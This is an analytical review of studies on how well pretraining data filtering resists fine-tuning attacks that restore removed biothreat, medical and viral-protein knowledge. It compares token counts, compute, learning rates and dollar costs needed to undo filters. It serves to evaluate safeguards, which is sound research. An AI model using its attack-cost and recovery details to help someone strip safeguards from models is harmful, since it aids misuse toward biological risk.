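Protein models differ from language models most obviously in the attacker's access to data. Someone attacking a language model has to assemble suitable documents, but protein sequences are mostly in public databases, where an attacker can find the ones removed from the training data by using the same labels the developer used to filter them out. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of collecting data out of their estimate, which seems reasonable for proteins but might not be for text.

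The attacker still needs some machine learning skill. This may become less of an obstacle, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may help users restore capabilities that developers have filtered out. The warning is a general concern, not the result of a test on these models.

Proteins may also be easier to relearn than specialist facts, because related proteins share patterns, so training on one teaches the model about others. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning quickly improved predictions for closely related viruses left out of the training data, but helped much less with more distant ones. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar limit with filtering, since removing only some viral families at 650 million parameters raised the loss mainly on those families.

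Information in the prompt matters less here, at least for ESM-2. The model reads one protein at a time, so a user can't give it a passage that contains the answer. Some newer protein models look up related sequences while they run, and Maiwald and colleagues suspect filtering would work less well on those models.

These scores are also harder to interpret for safety than WMDP-Bio scores, because no existing benchmark links a protein model's loss or correlation to biological risk. When a filter lowers a score, or the score is later restored, the model's dangerous abilities may not have changed.

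If filtering fails because the removed data is public, one remedy is to restrict the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for newly created pathogen data, with no restrictions on the vast majority of biological data. Maiwald, a co-author of the proposal, and his team found that models learned little about the removed families from other viruses, which supports the proposal. However, it reserves its strictest levels for data on what viruses and their variants do, on the assumption that such data contributes most to dangerous capabilities. The attack by Maiwald and colleagues used only plain sequences, which would get the lightest restrictions, and still restored the models' ability to predict mutation effects. Those sequences are already public, so controls on new data would not have prevented the attack.

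## Why the measured advantage of filtering varies between studies

Three research groups have measured how much longer filtering withstands fine-tuning than a safeguard added after pretraining, and their results differ widely. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, undoing the weak filter took 6.5 times as much biology text as undoing RMU. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found only a 1.5-fold advantage for a filter that deletes whole documents.

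Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. Their filters included two that act on individual tokens. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing loss masking took three times as much text as undoing the unlearning method RMU, and undoing token removal took 13 times as much. The headline advantage is roughly tenfold in both this paper and Deep Ignorance, but Rathi and Radford's figure is for token removal, which O'Brien and colleagues did not use in Deep Ignorance.

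The amount of text needed to undo filtering varies even more. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) followed much of Rathi and Radford's design, and its filtered model with about a billion parameters recovered after 100,000 tokens of medical text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had still not caught up after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens.

### Putting the attacks on one scale

Token counts alone are misleading because each token costs more computation in a larger model. A common rule puts the computation for training at

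$$C \approx 6\,P\,D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to change the weights. For the attack on the Deep Ignorance models, this gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.26 \times 10^{19}$$

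or about 13 exaFLOPs. The table applies the same rule to the other studies, using the largest model for which figures are available. Except in the first row, recovery means that the filtered model predicts text on the removed subject as well as the unfiltered model did before any attack.

| Study | Parameters | Subject removed | Rival method | Filtering's advantage | Where the count stops | Tokens | ExaFLOPs |
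|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biothreat proxy knowledge | Circuit breaking | Over 10× | End of attack, not recovered | 305 million | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues, weak filter | 254 million | Biology | RMU | 6.5× | Full recovery on Wikipedia text | 85 million | 0.26 |
| Rathi and Radford, document filter | 1.8 billion | Medicine | RMU | 1.5× | Full recovery on PubMed articles | Given as a share of pretraining | – |
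| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 1.03 billion | Medicine | RMU added to filtering | Not measured | Full recovery on PubMed articles | 0.10 million | 0.0006 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | None | Not measured | Full recovery on viral proteins | 0.8–1.3 billion | 14–24 |

Shilov and colleagues mixed the biology text with an equal amount of other text, so the computation in their row covers 170 million tokens of both kinds. For the protein models, the computation is the published figure, and the token count is calculated from it by applying the rule in reverse.

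The first row describes an incomplete recovery. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models were still worse than the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens, although Maiwald and colleagues cite that figure as the amount needed to recover what filtering had removed. Full recovery would take more than 13 exaFLOPs with O'Brien and colleagues' attack settings, and nobody has measured how much more. The filtered models' advantage over circuit breaking is therefore also a lower limit, whereas the ratios of 6.5 and 1.5 each compare two completed recoveries.

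The computation used in the completed recoveries varies by a factor of roughly 40,000. Between the two extremes, model size accounts for a factor of only three, and the number of tokens accounts for the rest.

### Predicting text and answering questions

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while the other rows in the table report its loss on text. A model's loss can fall without its answers improving, because the loss averages over every token in an article. Most of those tokens are ordinary words or phrases that recur from paper to paper, and a model can get better at predicting them without learning any medicine.

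Glarou and Jaggi found some evidence of this. Their method, DETER, starts from filtered data, but after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the documents in the corpus that are most medical. At a billion parameters, this raised the number of tokens needed for recovery from 0.10 million to 2.09 million. When they continued the attack well past that point, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, even though both had matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text.

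Matching a loss can be the harder target. In the protein experiment, the largest model needed two to five times as much computation to recover its loss on viral sequences as to recover its ability to predict the effects of mutations. The test sequences also mattered. The same model recovered its loss on human-infecting viruses with at most about 2.4 exaFLOPs, far below the figure in the table. The choice of test can therefore change the result severalfold for a single model, but that is far too little to explain the range in the table.

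I suspect a larger part of the explanation is whether the test text resembles the pretraining text. Shilov and colleagues trained, attacked and tested their models on Wikipedia. A filtered model had already learned how Wikipedia articles are written, so it mostly lacked biology. Undoing the weak filter took 62% as much biology text as the original model had been trained on. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, pretrained on educational web pages but attacked and tested with journal articles from PubMed. A model learns the layout and phrasing of these articles from a few batches, and the unfiltered model had been trained on much less text in this style.

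The token counts fit this explanation. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed about 4 billion tokens from the largest model's pretraining data, and the attacker needed only 100,000 tokens to reach the target, about as much text as a short novel. A model can't relearn medicine from that much text, but it could plausibly learn to write like a medical journal. If most of the improvement comes from style, a filtered model and an RMU model will reach the target after similar amounts of text, whatever medical knowledge each lacks, and the ratio between those amounts would move towards 1.

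Neither group tested this, but they could by fine-tuning the unfiltered model on the same articles and measuring when the filtered model catches up with it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their unfiltered model along with the others, so their comparison is less exposed to the problem.

### What the filters left behind

The amount of text removed doesn't predict how hard a filter is to undo. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of all tokens, more than any other study in the table, and their filter was the quickest to undo. Shilov and colleagues' weak filter removed under 4%. Their strict filter removed several more subjects but took only 8% more biology text to undo than the weak one.

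The size of the pieces of text that the filter removes seems to matter much more. Rathi and Radford's document filter flagged 18% of documents as medical, but about 77% of documents in the corpus contained some medical tokens, so at least 59% stayed in the training data with medical text in them. The filter also removed a lot of harmless text, because half of the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical.

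Before any attack, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. With token removal, the fraction was less than 1/7,000. Undoing token removal also took about nine times as much text as undoing document filtering. Because the corpus, model size, test and comparison method were the same, this is good evidence that stray passages in otherwise acceptable documents can make a filter easier to undo.

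Removing passing mentions may also help explain why the effect of the Deep Ignorance filter lasted so long. The strong filter deleted any document containing at least two listed terms, so it would have caught many passing mentions that a classifier judging whole documents would let through. But O'Brien and colleagues found little difference between their filters, and they did not test one that acts on single tokens.

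Estimates of the effect's size differ even between similar experiments. Glarou and Jaggi also tested token removal, with the same corpus and the same kind of attack, and found that undoing it took only 2.2 times as much text as undoing document filtering in a model with a billion parameters. Their models were smaller than Rathi and Radford's largest, and the ratio grew with model size, from 1.3 at 113 million parameters. The two groups also used different optimisers and filtering thresholds. Because such similar designs gave ratios of nine and 2.2, I would not put much weight on the exact value of 1.5.

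### The rival method and its settings

Circuit breaking was probably a weaker baseline than RMU, which held up better under the worst tampering attack in tests by Che and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues might therefore have found a smaller advantage for filtering if they had compared it with RMU instead of circuit breaking. The choice of baseline can't explain the difference between 6.5 and 1.5, because both figures come from comparisons with RMU.

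The way Rathi and Radford applied RMU could explain some of the variation. They trained it for 1,000 steps, well beyond the point where the loss on medical text stopped rising quickly. That loss reached 10.73, close to the 11.5 that a model would get by guessing at random among the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They also used PubMed documents as the forget set, the same kind of text they later used for the attack and the test, whereas the filter had to find medical text in web pages. This test was generous to RMU, as a fair comparison perhaps should be, and it would make filtering's advantage look smaller.

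Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that the low ratio is not specific to one experiment. When they applied RMU to models that were already filtered, recovery took 34% to 47% more text. In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, undoing RMU took only 15% as much biology text as undoing the weak filter. RMU may delay an attacker for longer, relative to filtering, when the attacker only has to match a loss on journal articles.

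### The attacker's settings

Rathi and Radford searched for the learning rate that restored each model in the fewest steps. The rates they chose lay between 0.0003 and 0.001, at least 15 times the 0.00002 that O'Brien and colleagues used. Small models usually tolerate higher rates, so the rate in the Deep Ignorance attack wasn't necessarily 15 times too low. But the rate clearly matters for the Deep Ignorance models, since Rosati and colleagues brought one of them to their target score at a rate of 0.00003 but not at 0.00001.

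Large batches also inflate some of the token counts. Each step of the Wikipedia attack covered about 520,000 tokens, half of them biology, while Rathi and Radford used 40,960 tokens per step. If Glarou and Jaggi used the same batch size as Rathi and Radford, their filtered model recovered in two or three steps, compared with 325 for the weak filter on Wikipedia. Counting steps instead of tokens would shrink the gap between these two experiments from about 1,700-fold to 130-fold.

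Very short attacks can also make the measured advantage unstable. If Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model also recovered within a few steps, an advantage of 1.5 times could be the difference between two steps and three, and a small change in the attack might alter it.

The attack text closely matched the test in every study, so its quality probably explains less of the variation than the learning rate does. Shilov and colleagues also mixed in unrelated text, but this probably mattered little, since a similar mixture did not strengthen the Deep Ignorance attack.

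### Which causes the evidence can separate

Experiments have varied only a few of these causes while holding the others fixed. Rathi and Radford isolated the effect of filtering tokens instead of documents, and Rosati and colleagues showed the effect of the learning rate on a single filtered model. The protein experiment isolated the effect of the choice of test, though not in a language model.

Model size does not explain why Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering than Shilov and colleagues did. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering's lead over RMU grew with model size, and their largest model is seven times as big as the one Shilov and colleagues trained on Wikipedia. If size were the main cause, Rathi and Radford should have found the larger advantage.

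Because Deep Ignorance differs from the other two studies in subject, model, comparison method, test and attack, the published figures cannot explain the gap between their results. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so another group could apply RMU to the unfiltered one and attack it alongside the filtered ones. They would need to try several learning rates and record both the loss on the proxy papers and the WMDP-Bio score as the attack proceeds. This would require no new pretraining and would directly measure how much the choice of comparison method and test changes the result.

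### Whether larger models are cheaper to restore

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to recover what was filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models need a larger share and describe the two results as contrary, but the two groups chose their pretraining budgets differently.

Write $T$ for the tokens needed for recovery and $D$ for the tokens used in pretraining, and suppose that $T$ grows with the number of parameters as $P^{a}$. Rathi and Radford increased $D$ in proportion to $P$, the usual recipe for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. The share then behaves as

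$$\frac{T}{D} \propto P^{\,a-1} \ \text{(budget grows with size)}, \qquad \frac{T}{D} \propto P^{\,a} \ \text{(fixed budget)}$$

For any $a$ between 0 and 1, the share falls with model size under the first budget and rises under the second. For example, if doubling a model's size raised $T$ by 40%, the share would fall by 30% under the first budget and rise by 40% under the second.

Glarou and Jaggi also trained larger models on more tokens, about 20 per parameter, and report absolute token counts. The next table compares their document-filtered models with protein models trained with the widest filter.

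| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining | ExaFLOPs to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% | 0.00009 |
| Medicine, 224 million | 4.5 billion | 0.12 million | 0.003% | 0.00016 |
| Medicine, 521 million | 10 billion | 0.12 million | 0.001% | 0.0004 |
| Medicine, 1.03 billion | 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 0.0006 |
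| Proteins, 150 million | 315 billion | 0.3–0.5 billion | 0.1–0.2% | 0.29–0.44 |
| Proteins, 650 million | 315 billion | 1.1–1.2 billion | 0.3–0.4% | 4.1–4.6 |
| Proteins, 3 billion | 315 billion | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.2–0.4% | 14–24 |

For medicine, the share fell about twelvefold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of tokens fell by only about a quarter, so nearly all of the decline in the share comes from the larger pretraining budget. The computation needed for recovery rose sevenfold over the same range, because each token takes more computation in a larger model.

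The budgets don't fully explain the difference, because the token count rose with model size for proteins but not for medicine. A likely reason is that filtering affected the larger protein models more, so they had more to relearn. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, filtering worsened the models' predictions of correct answers to medical questions by about the same amount at every size. The token count for proteins may also have stopped rising, since the ranges at 650 million and 3 billion parameters overlap.

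Measured by the computation an attacker needs, larger models are harder to restore in both studies. This gives developers only limited reassurance, because in Glarou and Jaggi's design the largest model takes about 83 times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest, but only seven times as much to restore. If that pattern continued, undoing a filter would take less and less computation relative to pretraining as models grew.

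The change of denominator does not affect Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering's lead over RMU grows with model size, because at each size they compare two models with the same pretraining budget. It is unknown whether the trend continues in much larger models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous material from the few examples a filter misses, which would reverse the trend.

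### The price of computing and the price of data

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four fine-tuning runs, and assign about 10 processor-hours to a single run that updates all the weights. At $5 per processor-hour, that run would cost about $50.

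The original wording could also mean that each run took 17 hours, and so cost $170. The conversion above supports the lower figure. At 34% of an H100's peak speed, the efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume for their own models, 13 exaFLOPs take between 10 and 11 hours.

In either case, the estimate covers only the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, which did not fully restore the filtered models. An attack ten times as long would still cost only $500 to $1,700. I don't think computing costs would stop anyone otherwise able to build a biological weapon.

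O'Brien and colleagues had largely conceded this in their original paper, before the estimate appeared. They argued that good training data could be the real bottleneck. Li and colleagues had spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, from which O'Brien and colleagues inferred that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect suitable data. They expected data on actual weapons to be harder to assemble than harmless proxies.

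The $200,000 is a weak guide to an attacker's costs. It paid for text and for expert-written test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and it covered cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology. The biology papers came from PubMed, so the work was in selecting them rather than writing them. But an attacker may lack the expertise to tell which papers matter, and could train on the wrong ones.

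How much data an attacker needs also depends on which of the token counts above applies. The attack on the Deep Ignorance models made two passes through 24,453 papers, averaging roughly 6,200 tokens each. If 100,000 tokens were enough, as in Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiment, the attacker would need only about 16 papers, and data would hardly be an obstacle. But 16 papers can teach a model little beyond the facts they contain, and an attacker who wants to restore broad factual knowledge needs text that covers it. For the kind of knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, O'Brien and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger than it appears from the small token counts.

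The argument fails for viral proteins, because the missing sequences are in public databases, and for medicine, where both groups used a free collection of journal articles. For the Deep Ignorance models, Maiwald and colleagues assume that a suitable dataset is readily available, which they admit may not always be true.

O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects the success of the attack. Researchers could study this safely with a filtered medical model. They could give teams fixed budgets to collect their own training text, then test the resulting models on questions the teams had not seen. Only some teams should include doctors, because much of the dispute is about the value of expertise.
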